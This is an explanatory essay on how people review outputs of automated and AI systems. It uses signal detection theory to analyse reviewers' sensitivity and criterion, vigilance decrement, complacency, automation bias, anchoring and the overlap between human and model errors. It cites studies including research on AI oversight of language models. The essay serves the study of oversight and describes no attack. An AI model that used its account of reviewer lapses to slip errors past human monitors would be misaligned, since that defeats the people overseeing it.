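# How full automation removes human case-by-case discrimination, and where augmentation ends and automation begins

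## What a person who can tell right outputs from wrong ones adds

Computer systems now draft medical reports, assess applications for credit and welfare benefits, and write changes to software, but they are sometimes wrong. Under augmentation, a person judges each output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist reads the draft report on a scan and corrects it before anyone treats the patient. Under automation, the output takes effect without a person judging it. The same system, with the same error rate, can be used either way, but only augmentation gives someone the chance to notice an error in a particular patient's report before it affects treatment.

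Per-instance discrimination is the ability to tell whether a particular output is likely to be wrong. ("Discrimination" here is the psychologist's word for telling one case from another, not unfair treatment.) Concern about how well people do this is older than modern AI. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on keeping watch, the surveillance problems of the Second World War never went away, and automatic control has since changed the human operator from an active controller to something more like an executive, as the engineer Thomas Sheridan described in 1970.

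*The augmentation-automation boundary is discrimination not accuracy*, a short recent working note, considers an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that is right 90% of the time but gives no useful sign of which outputs are wrong. According to the note, the agent is fine as an assistant because a person catches the errors, but dangerous as automation because nobody does. Under automation, errors go uncaught almost by definition, unless some other check replaces the person. But the claim about assistants rests on the generous assumption that the person catches every error. Researchers can measure how many errors a person really catches, using tools that long predate AI agents.

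### Approval, monitoring and absence

Most deployments fall somewhere between a person approving every output and a system that nobody watches. When a person must approve each output, nothing happens until they do. When a person monitors the system and can intervene, outputs take effect unless that person stops them. Whether monitoring counts as augmentation depends on the individual output. If the monitor looked at the output and could have stopped it in time, a person judged it. If the monitor wasn't looking, or the output took effect too fast for anyone to react, it was automated, even though someone was assigned to watch. One person monitoring a system will usually produce a mixture of the two, and the automated share grows with speed and volume. With no human approval or monitoring, every output is automated, even if people built the system carefully and audit it once a year.

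In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because the operator can still step in before any harm is done. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring plus intervention and split it into layers. A radiologist who corrects the AI-generated report of one patient works in the real-time layer. A designer who watches for drift (a gradual worsening as the cases or the model change) and eventually retrains the system works in the systemic layer. Both are oversight, but only the radiologist's work makes the arrangement augmentation, because the designer intervenes after the individual reports have had their effect.

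The person judging outputs also needs the power to act on that judgment. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades in 2020, it had an External Advisory Group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

A person can also have full authority and simply accept every output. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make under the influence of a system's recommendation, and holds that a process is in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The limiting case, in which a person approves outputs without separating right from wrong ones, is more exactly called nominal review. The EDPS cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending, and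 which officers are said to have followed frequently. Frequent agreement is a reason to look closer, but it proves little by itself, because a reviewer who discriminates perfectly will also agree most of the time with a system that is mostly right. A closer look would have to establish whether the reviewer's disagreements fall on the wrong outputs.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of outputs in a batch that are right, so knowing it does not help anyone pick out the wrong ones.

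Many systems can also attach a confidence to each output, which can be judged on two further properties, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the average success rate at that confidence, so about 80% of the outputs marked 80% should be right. Discrimination is the degree to which right outputs get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. A system can do well on one property and badly on the other, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents on the two separately.

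A system that assigns 90% confidence to every output and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for finding errors. Right and wrong outputs get the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. If a reviewer has time to check 200 of its 1,000 outputs, the scores can't help them choose which ones, and on average those 200 will contain 20 of the 100 errors.

A second system could have the same 90% accuracy but state 98% confidence on 800 outputs (784 of them right) and 58% on the other 200 (116 right). It is just as well calibrated, but its AUROC is about 0.86, and a reviewer who reads only the 200 low-confidence outputs will see 84 of the 100 errors. A system can also separate right outputs from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it states 60% on everything it gets right and 50% on everything it gets wrong.

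People can fail to discriminate in the same way. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all is right about 900, a score of 90%, but has contributed nothing. A reviewer who flags 100 outputs at random will on average catch 10 errors and wrongly flag 90 good outputs, for a score of 82%. The second reviewer scores lower, although neither can tell a right output from a wrong one. Percentage agreement with the truth is therefore a poor way to grade a reviewer when most outputs are right.

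### How to measure a reviewer

Two rates together measure how well a reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer flags. If the two rates are equal, the flags carry no information about which outputs are wrong. Both rates are 0% for a reviewer who approves everything, 10% for one who flags a tenth of outputs at random, and 100% for one who rejects everything.

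Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the middle of the twentieth century, explains how the two rates are related. Each output raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, perhaps because of an odd number or a citation that looks off. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average, but some look fine and some right outputs look strange, so the levels of suspicion for the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The reviewer flags any output that raises suspicion above a certain level, called the criterion. The distance between the two curves, called sensitivity or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer separates wrong outputs from right ones, regardless of how readily they flag.

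In symbols,

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is about 0.67 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The criterion has a formula of its own, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives as c = −½[z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A positive c means a reviewer who is slow to flag, and a negative c one who is quick to.

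Signal detection theory is attractive because it measures accuracy and bias independently and applies equally to a human, a machine or the two together, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) explain in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who oversee AI because, they argue, effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a different index where test results show that they are not.

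### A thousand outputs, and then ten thousand

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong, with a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Their d′ is 0.67 + 1.64, or about 2.3. They catch 75 of the wrong outputs and let 25 through, whereas all 100 would pass without a reviewer. They also wrongly flag 45 of the 900 right outputs. The error rate falls from 10% among all the outputs to less than 3% among the 880 they approve.

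A person can get quite different results by moving the criterion, even though their ability stays the same. With a d′ of 2.3, they catch about 93% of wrong outputs if they flag on slighter suspicion and tolerate a 20% false-alarm rate, but only about half if they require strong evidence and hold false alarms to 1%.

| Batch and reviewer | Errors caught | Errors let through | Right outputs wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
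|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs, 10% wrong, no reviewer | 0 | 100 | 0 | – |
| Same batch, 5% false alarms | 75 | 25 | 45 | 63% |
| Same batch, 20% false alarms | 93 | 7 | 180 | 34% |
| Same batch, 1% false alarms | 50 | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 10,000 outputs, 1% wrong, 5% false alarms | 75 | 25 | 495 | 13% |
| Same batch, 1% false alarms | 50 | 50 | 99 | 34% |

A high detection rate alone is therefore not enough to recommend an overseer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, explains its measures using an example with a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. The formula gives this overseer a d′ of about 2.1, slightly below that of the reviewer who catches 75%. Of the thousand outputs, it would reject 99 wrong ones and 522 good ones. *Beyond Accuracy* also records whether a rejection names the actual fault, because an overseer that rejects outputs readily will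 reject some wrong ones by chance.

Machines have criteria too, and engineers can set them. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots an imperfect alarm for aircraft on a collision course. With a neutral threshold, the alarm sounded for 78% of real conflicts and 29% of harmless passes. With a lower threshold, it sounded for 91% and 47%. The change hardly affected d′, the alarm's ability to distinguish conflicts from harmless passes, which went from about 1.3 to about 1.4.

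The last two rows of the table concern a better system. Suppose its error rate falls to 1% and it produces 10,000 outputs. There are again 100 errors, and the same reviewer, using the same criterion, again catches 75. But the reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 right outputs, which is 495. Only 75 of the 570 flags, or about 13%, are real errors. A flag is therefore much less likely to be correct than before, although the reviewer is just as good at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

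This is a general feature of looking for rare things. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that often only a small proportion of a detector's warnings are true, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. Wickens and Colcombe report that well over half of all conflict alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false. A stricter criterion helps somewhat, but it misses half the errors. So whether the person is still worth having at a 1% error rate depends on how much harm an error does and how much work review takes. The benefit per output read is a tenth of what it was, because the reviewer must now read 10,000 outputs to stop 75 errors instead of 1,000.

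### When the reviewer and the system miss the same things

The 75% in the example is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, which is the rate that matters. It may be much lower than the reviewer's general competence would suggest, because the cases a system gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

In control rooms, flight decks and automated factories, an automated monitor raises an alarm, and a person then examines the data and confirms or dismisses the alarm. In the classic treatment of this arrangement, *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled the person and the monitor as a single detection system. Both observe the same process through noisy, partially correlated channels, so noise that causes one to err is likely to cause the other to err too.

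A little arithmetic shows how much the correlation matters. Let the machine have a d′ of 2.0 and the person 1.5. If the noise in their evidence is unrelated, the squares add, and somebody who combined the two sources ideally would reach √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detection rises from 64% for the machine alone to 80% for the pair. If the noise has a correlation ρ, the best attainable value follows from

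d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ at 0.5, the joint d′ is only 2.08 and detection is 67%. With ρ at 0.75, the joint d′ is exactly 2.0, so the person adds nothing, although they are as good at the task as before. These figures are upper limits, because real people don't weigh two sources ideally.

In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested the idea by having people monitor a system together with an automated alarm. The person and the alarm used information that was independent, partly independent or dependent. The more dependent the information, the lower the pair's sensitivity, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif suspected that the more dependent conditions were closer to real life.

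Sorkin and Woods also showed that the criterion at which an automated monitor performs best alone, then the usual choice, is not the best one for the monitor and the person together. Their joint performance depends on how the machine's criterion interacts with the person's strategy and workload. An alarm that goes off constantly uses up the attention of the person who has to check it. As Wickens and Colcombe summarize, the combination may beat the human alone only when the machine's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

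Shi, Christ and colleagues give the most direct figures for present-day AI in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). They collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items of the kind that overseers of AI face, such as factual claims, plans for unsafe actions and possible deception, and took the most common answer of three people as the human verdict. These three-person committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. If the committees' mistakes had been unrelated to Sonnet's, they would have been right on about 62.5% of the items Sonnet got wrong, but they were right on 36.7%. They were right on about 76% of the items Sonnet got right.

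The 36.7% figure may not generalize, because the raters came from an online crowd-work pool and Shi and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which models do poorly. The raters also answered the questions from scratch rather than judging whether a given output was wrong. A reviewer's detection rate could be higher, because people can often see that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, or lower, if seeing the answer first makes it more persuasive. Still, the overlap is large, and it would be unjustified to assume that it is absent elsewhere. In screening mammography, lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026).

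Human and model errors overlap only partly, and people seem to be a better second opinion than another model. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and those of Google's Gemini. Someone who always knew whether to take the committee's answer or Sonnet's would have scored 78.0%, nearly 13 points above Sonnet alone.

The reviewer has to know which answer to take. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the opposite happened on 15.5%, so a reviewer who replaced every output with their own view would have made the results slightly worse. In other test sets the room for improvement is smaller still. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, and that simply combining the two sets of judgements gained 0.4 percentage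 points over the AI alone. Complementarity, in which person and system together outperform either alone, is only one possible outcome. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the assisted person does best under some conditions, the AI alone does best under others, and under still others the person would have done better without the AI. Which of these holds depends on how capable the AI is and how far its information overlaps with the person's.

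### The record of errors

A reviewer stops errors and, by flagging them, also shows the organization how often the system is wrong. This second contribution is easy to overlook because it takes no extra work while the review is going on.

In the thousand-output example the reviewer flags 120 outputs, or 12%. That is not the error rate, since some flags are mistaken and some errors go unflagged. But if the organization knows the reviewer's two rates, it can work backwards:

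error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

which gives (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.10. Should the system deteriorate until 20% of its outputs are wrong, the same reviewer would flag about 190 in a thousand, and somebody would presumably ask why. With a reviewer who approves everything, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the flags say nothing about the error rate at all.

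When automation removes the reviewer, it also removes the reviewer's judgments as data on how often the system is wrong. A figure such as "the system is right 90% of the time" then describes only the period when somebody was checking. Some errors still surface because the program crashes or a customer complains. But a person wrongly refused a benefit may never appeal, and a missed finding on a scan may come to light years later with nothing to connect it to the software. Complaints are therefore a sample skewed toward errors that somebody else was able to recognize.

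Ending case-by-case review also weakens oversight by people who never reviewed individual outputs. In the systemic layer that Gaube and colleagues describe, overseers act on aggregate data gathered over days or weeks. Their example is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding on head scans, where the oversight software records diagnoses for later audit and clinical safety officers watch for drift. If no radiologist reads the scans independently, the log records the system's own conclusions, and drift in those conclusions is hard to tell from a change in the patients. Without independent readings, the hospital also cannot measure how much human and machine errors overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* points out that a hospital can audit this overlap only where it can adjudicate cases against a reference standard, and that repeating the audit after every change is hardest where the vendor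 updates the software often.

An organization can automate and still keep a record of errors if it pays someone to check a random sample of outputs afterwards. By then the outputs have already taken effect, so the check can't stop individual errors. The sample also has to be large when errors are rare. At a 1% error rate, 200 sampled outputs will contain two errors on average, far too few to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate.

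### Removing the step and losing the ability

Removing the reviewer is a decision that somebody makes on a particular date. In the running example, the number of errors that get through immediately rises from 25 to 100. The change shows up on any diagram of the process, and the organization can reverse it as long as it still has people who can do the work.

Human review can also weaken while the reviewer remains in place. Gan and Gan distinguish a reviewer who defers to an automated aid from one whose competence has deteriorated, and both from an expert who has not been following the situation. Each problem needs a different remedy. A reviewer who defers may be as able as ever but need more evidence before objecting. One whose competence has declined is less able to tell right outputs from wrong ones (a lower d′), so asking them to speak up more will mostly produce false alarms.

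Either can look like good news from outside. Suppose the reviewer's d′ falls from 2.3 to 1.0 while their false-alarm rate stays at 5%. They now catch only about 26 of the 100 errors, and their flags fall from 120 to 71. Anyone who puts 71 into the formula above, with the reviewer's old rates, will conclude that the system's error rate has dropped from 10% to 3%.

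## How attention and deference weaken review

A reviewer can let more errors through without losing any skill. They may no longer examine every output, or may examine each one but require stronger evidence before objecting. Both changes can lead to the same number of missed errors, but the number of false alarms will differ.

The reviewer in the earlier example catches 75 of 100 wrong outputs and wrongly flags 45 of 900 right ones. If they read only a random 40% of the outputs and approve the rest unread, they catch 30 errors and wrongly flag 18 right outputs, on average. If they read everything but adopt a criterion so strict that they also catch only 30 errors, they wrongly flag almost no right outputs.

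| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 100 | Right outputs wrongly flagged, of 900 | d′ over the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 75 | 45 | 2.3 |
| Reads 40%, approves the rest unread | 30 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Reads everything, stricter criterion | 30 | 2 | 2.3 |

A reviewer who skips some outputs has a lower d′ over the whole batch, even if they judge the outputs they do read as well as ever. Urging reviewers to flag more outputs helps if their criterion has become too strict. It does little if they are skipping outputs, because they will raise more false alarms on the ones they read and still miss every error in the rest. Reviewers may both skip outputs and apply too strict a criterion, and many experiments don't report the false alarms needed to distinguish the two.

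### Watching for a long time

During the Second World War, British radar operators on submarine patrol seemed to miss more signals the longer they watched, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a laboratory version of their task. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step each second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The double jumps were easy to see, and the watchers only had to press a key when they saw one. Over a two-hour watch, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. When Mackworth alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests, their performance did not decline.

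Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. They have since observed it in people who look for intrusions into computer networks, drive semi-automated trains and supervise industrial processes.

Mackworth worked before signal detection theory and counted misses, so his figures do not show whether his observers became less able to detect signals or less willing to respond. Later experiments found both. Parasuraman (1979), in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention*, found that sensitivity (d′) fell when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In less demanding tasks, observers mostly became less willing to respond. Checking a fast stream of outputs against remembered rules looks more like the demanding case, so reviewers could plausibly lose sensitivity too.

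Changes in sensitivity (d′) are hard to measure in any one case because people in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms. If the detection rate stays the same, a fall in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises d′ by about 0.8, but a few hundred harmless events are too few to tell those two rates apart.

Declining attention threatens monitoring more than approval. If a monitor's attention lapses for a minute, that minute's outputs take effect unchecked, whereas outputs that need a reviewer's approval wait until the reviewer's attention returns. This protects against lapses only as long as the reviewer has to look at an output to approve it.

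### Checking less because the system has been right

Complacency means reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on what else the person has to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation, while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

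The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. People seem to become complacent about a consistent system even when it isn't very reliable, perhaps because nothing prompts them to look again.

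When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. They were clearly able to see a malfunction, and complacency changed where they looked. It therefore resembles the case of the reviewer who reads 40% of the outputs, whose judgement stays intact for whatever they examine while d′ over the whole stream falls.

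Some of this reduced checking is sensible. A person with three tasks should spend less time on the one a machine handles well, and an operator who checked everything constantly would fly worse. But the operator decides how often to check based on how the system has behaved so far, which is a poor guide to a failure it has not had yet.

Automation bias, a related concept, concerns both how often people check a system's output and how they use it. It is the tendency to follow the output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system fails to flag. Researchers call the first a commission error when the output is wrong, and the second an omission error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment on both errors that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999.

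Eighty undergraduates flew a simulation in which they tracked a target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

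People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people who had never had an aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one person followed none of them, and 23% followed all six, even though the gauge or map that contradicted each instruction was on the same screen.

The aided group still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. By subtraction, the aided group got 83.0 right on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and the unaided group got 71.9. On the twelve events the aid handled wrongly, the unaided group got almost all right (about 11.8), while the aided group got fewer than half (about 5.6). An organization that measured only the total would see the overall improvement but miss the worse performance on those twelve events.

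Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain this result, because participants guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also did not find the work easier or track the target better, so the aid did not obviously free effort for anything else.

Skitka distinguishes two explanations for commission errors. People may follow the machine's instruction without looking for other evidence, which lowers their d′ because they lack the information they need to discriminate. Or they may notice contrary evidence and discount it, which means they have set a stricter criterion for contradicting the machine.

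A second experiment suggests that omission and commission errors need different remedies. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and gave some participants training about automation bias. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because a trained person can doubt a wrong instruction but gets no cue when the aid fails to report a problem. The two-person crews did no better than individuals on either kind of error. A second signature on an approval form may therefore add much less than it appears to, since both people may be relying on the same aid.

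### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are attentive and have no automated aid. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping images of everyday objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

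The low-prevalence effect is mostly a change in people's criterion for reporting a target. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people missed more targets when targets were rare but also raised fewer false alarms, with little change in sensitivity (d′). Some of the misses may be hasty key presses by people used to answering "no". When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared, though Wolfe's group later found that it persisted in harder searches.

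A stricter criterion can also be the right response to rarity. Suppose the reviewer in the running example chose a 5% false-alarm rate because, when 10% of outputs were wrong, it struck the best balance between the cost of a missed error and the cost of a false alarm. When errors become rarer, each suspicious output is more likely to be harmless, so the best criterion is stricter. In signal detection theory it moves by

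ln(new odds of a right output / old odds) / d′

which here is ln(99/9)/2.3, or about one standard deviation. The reviewer's false-alarm rate should fall to about 0.4% and their detection rate to about 36%.

The last section assumed that the reviewer kept the same criterion when the system improved, and so caught 75 of the 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. A reviewer who adjusts it in this way catches 36. The system makes a tenth as many errors as before, but the share of outputs that are wrong and get through falls only about fourfold, from 2.5% to 0.64%. This is still the best result given how the reviewer weighs missed errors against false alarms. The adjustment becomes a problem when missed errors now matter more and nobody has told the reviewer, or when the reviewer estimates the error rate from a month with unusually few errors.

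Reviewers can still tell errors from correct outputs, so an organization can restore their earlier threshold for flagging an error. It can tell them how much harm a missed error can do, stop penalizing false alarms, or add known errors to the outputs so that finding one is no longer unusual.

### Losing track of the situation

An output can look reasonable on its own but be wrong for the situation. A proposed route may be sensible unless a road has closed, and an agent's edit to a program may be sound unless a colleague changed the same function that morning. Someone who has followed the work knows these things, but someone who sees only a sequence of finished proposals may not, and then right and wrong outputs look equally plausible. The two bell curves move closer together and d′ itself falls, however carefully the person reads.

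Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. They use "situation awareness" to mean knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system (software that applies rules taken from specialists), in arrangements ranging from fully manual to fully automated. When the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Awareness suffered most under full automation and less at intermediate levels, where the person still took part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working something out to passively receiving it.

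Even a skilled reviewer can lose track of the work within one session, so this problem is separate from the loss of skill through lack of practice that Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The reviewer needs the missing information and time to absorb it, or a role in the work that keeps them informed, rather than encouragement to flag more cases.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found that as automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after the automation failed got worse. The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyze information to choosing what to do. An AI system that recommends a decision is on the riskier side of that line even if a person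 must approve it.

The pattern may not hold for professionals in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied that the experiment did not properly test the trade-off, because the meta-analysis concerned what happens when automation fails. The disagreement is still a good reason not to apply the results from 18 mostly simpler experiments directly to experienced staff.

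### When the AI's answer is already on the screen

In the flight simulations, people had to notice for themselves that something was wrong. A reviewer of AI outputs is usually shown the output and asked to judge it, so they don't have to remember to look. But the AI's suggestion can shift their own estimate toward it, an effect called anchoring.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction beside each image. They had a 10-second countdown for half the images in each round. The predictions came from a working model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

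Without the countdown, the AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But laboratories often care about whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample, a threshold for one form of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, experts crossed this threshold to agree with a prediction that contradicted their earlier view. They went from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38.

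The paper's "7% automation bias rate" comes from the 38 cases. That is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates the chance that a wrong prediction will mislead an expert. On the other hand, Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI. Some experts would have crossed the threshold on a second attempt anyway, so some of the improvements and errors attributed to the AI may have been ordinary inconsistency.

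Anchoring shows up more clearly in the estimates themselves. In a statistical model of the aided estimates, the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. If an expert would have said 20% alone and the AI predicts 40%, roughly those weights give an aided estimate of about 29%. That shrinks the disagreement from 20 points to 11 and puts the sample on the AI's side of the threshold.

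If anchoring shrank every disagreement by the same proportion, large disagreements would still be larger than small ones. The reviewer could still tell suspicious outputs from ordinary ones, but fewer outputs would exceed any fixed level of suspicion. In signal detection terms, the reviewer would have a stricter criterion but the same sensitivity (d′). Recording the reviewer's own answer before showing them the AI's would preserve the original disagreement. The experts did discount the worse predictions somewhat, but not completely.

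Time pressure made the experts rely on the AI more, and the two weights became nearly equal at 0.50 and 0.48. The experts made 19 right-to-wrong reversals both with and without the countdown, but the countdown raised the average error in those reversals from 19.4 to 27.8 points. A hospital that counted only reversals would miss this increase.

The largest recent experiment on reviewing AI suggestions used a more clerical task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. Each person reviewed ten tables, marking the figure attributed to the AI in each as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

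Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. They flagged fewer incorrect figures than the other half, which Beck and colleagues present in their abstract as evidence of reduced engagement. But they also wrongly flagged fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. We would expect fewer flags of both kinds, with no loss of accuracy, if these participants had applied a stricter criterion for flagging. This is an interpretation, because Beck and colleagues do not calculate d′, which measures how well people tell correct figures from incorrect ones, but there is little sign that the extra work made people worse at this.

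The same caution applies to the finding that sceptics make better reviewers. Participants who had expressed more negative attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and scored higher overall, but they also flagged more correct figures. Flagging readily is a good strategy when four out of seven figures are wrong, but it could lower accuracy in a batch where 1% of outputs are wrong. An organization that chose its reviewers for their scepticism might therefore mainly get more false alarms.

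Some expected effects did not appear. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures correct for some participants and incorrect for others, but this did not affect how they judged the rest. Three examples may be too few to produce the complacency that took about 20 minutes to develop in the flight simulation. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no reliable effect either.

### Experts doing their own work

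Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from students and online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this matters. Among the studies they reviewed, they count nine that found automation bias (one is listed twice) and four that did not. Five of those that found it used workers on Amazon's crowd-work platform, often for tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks close to their real jobs. The studies that did find bias among experts on realistic tasks had much weaker evidence for it.

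The comparison is suggestive, but the studies differed in more than their participants. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, where it is hard for anyone to see that a particular prediction is wrong. Counting studies also does not show how large the effects were. Experts are susceptible too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, though the less experienced were more likely to follow them. In the pathology experiment, more experienced people also relied on the AI less, but they did not ignore it.

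The best evidence that people can catch a system's errors in real work comes from a technical fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide which reports of child neglect or maltreatment to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. Some of the inputs were wrong, often because database queries returned zeros, so the screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores the screeners saw with those the tool should have shown.

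The screeners' decisions followed the risk score more closely after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were good at noticing when it understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30% when it was not. If a decision to investigate counts as a flag that the score is too low, these rates give a d′ of about 0.8. Later home visits supported the screeners' judgement. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

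Screeners did less well when the tool overstated the risk. The tool marked the cases with the highest scores for mandatory investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop them. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked by mistake. They were therefore less likely to investigate when the mark was wrong, but they still investigated most of the wrongly marked families.

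These figures understate the screeners' ability in one respect, because they had to consider more than risk. A screener might rightly investigate a low-scoring case because of what the caller said. The errors were also often mild, so there was sometimes little to notice. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied decisions people had already made, so they could not test which features of the job had helped.

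Several features of the screeners' work may have helped them catch mistaken scores. They heard the call themselves, and they had time to open the records from which the tool calculated its score, where the correct information was still available. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started afterwards would do as well. Unlike the monitors in the flight simulations, who watched for a machine to fail while they did something else, the screeners had judging the case as their main task and used the score as one piece of evidence.

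### When review becomes nominal

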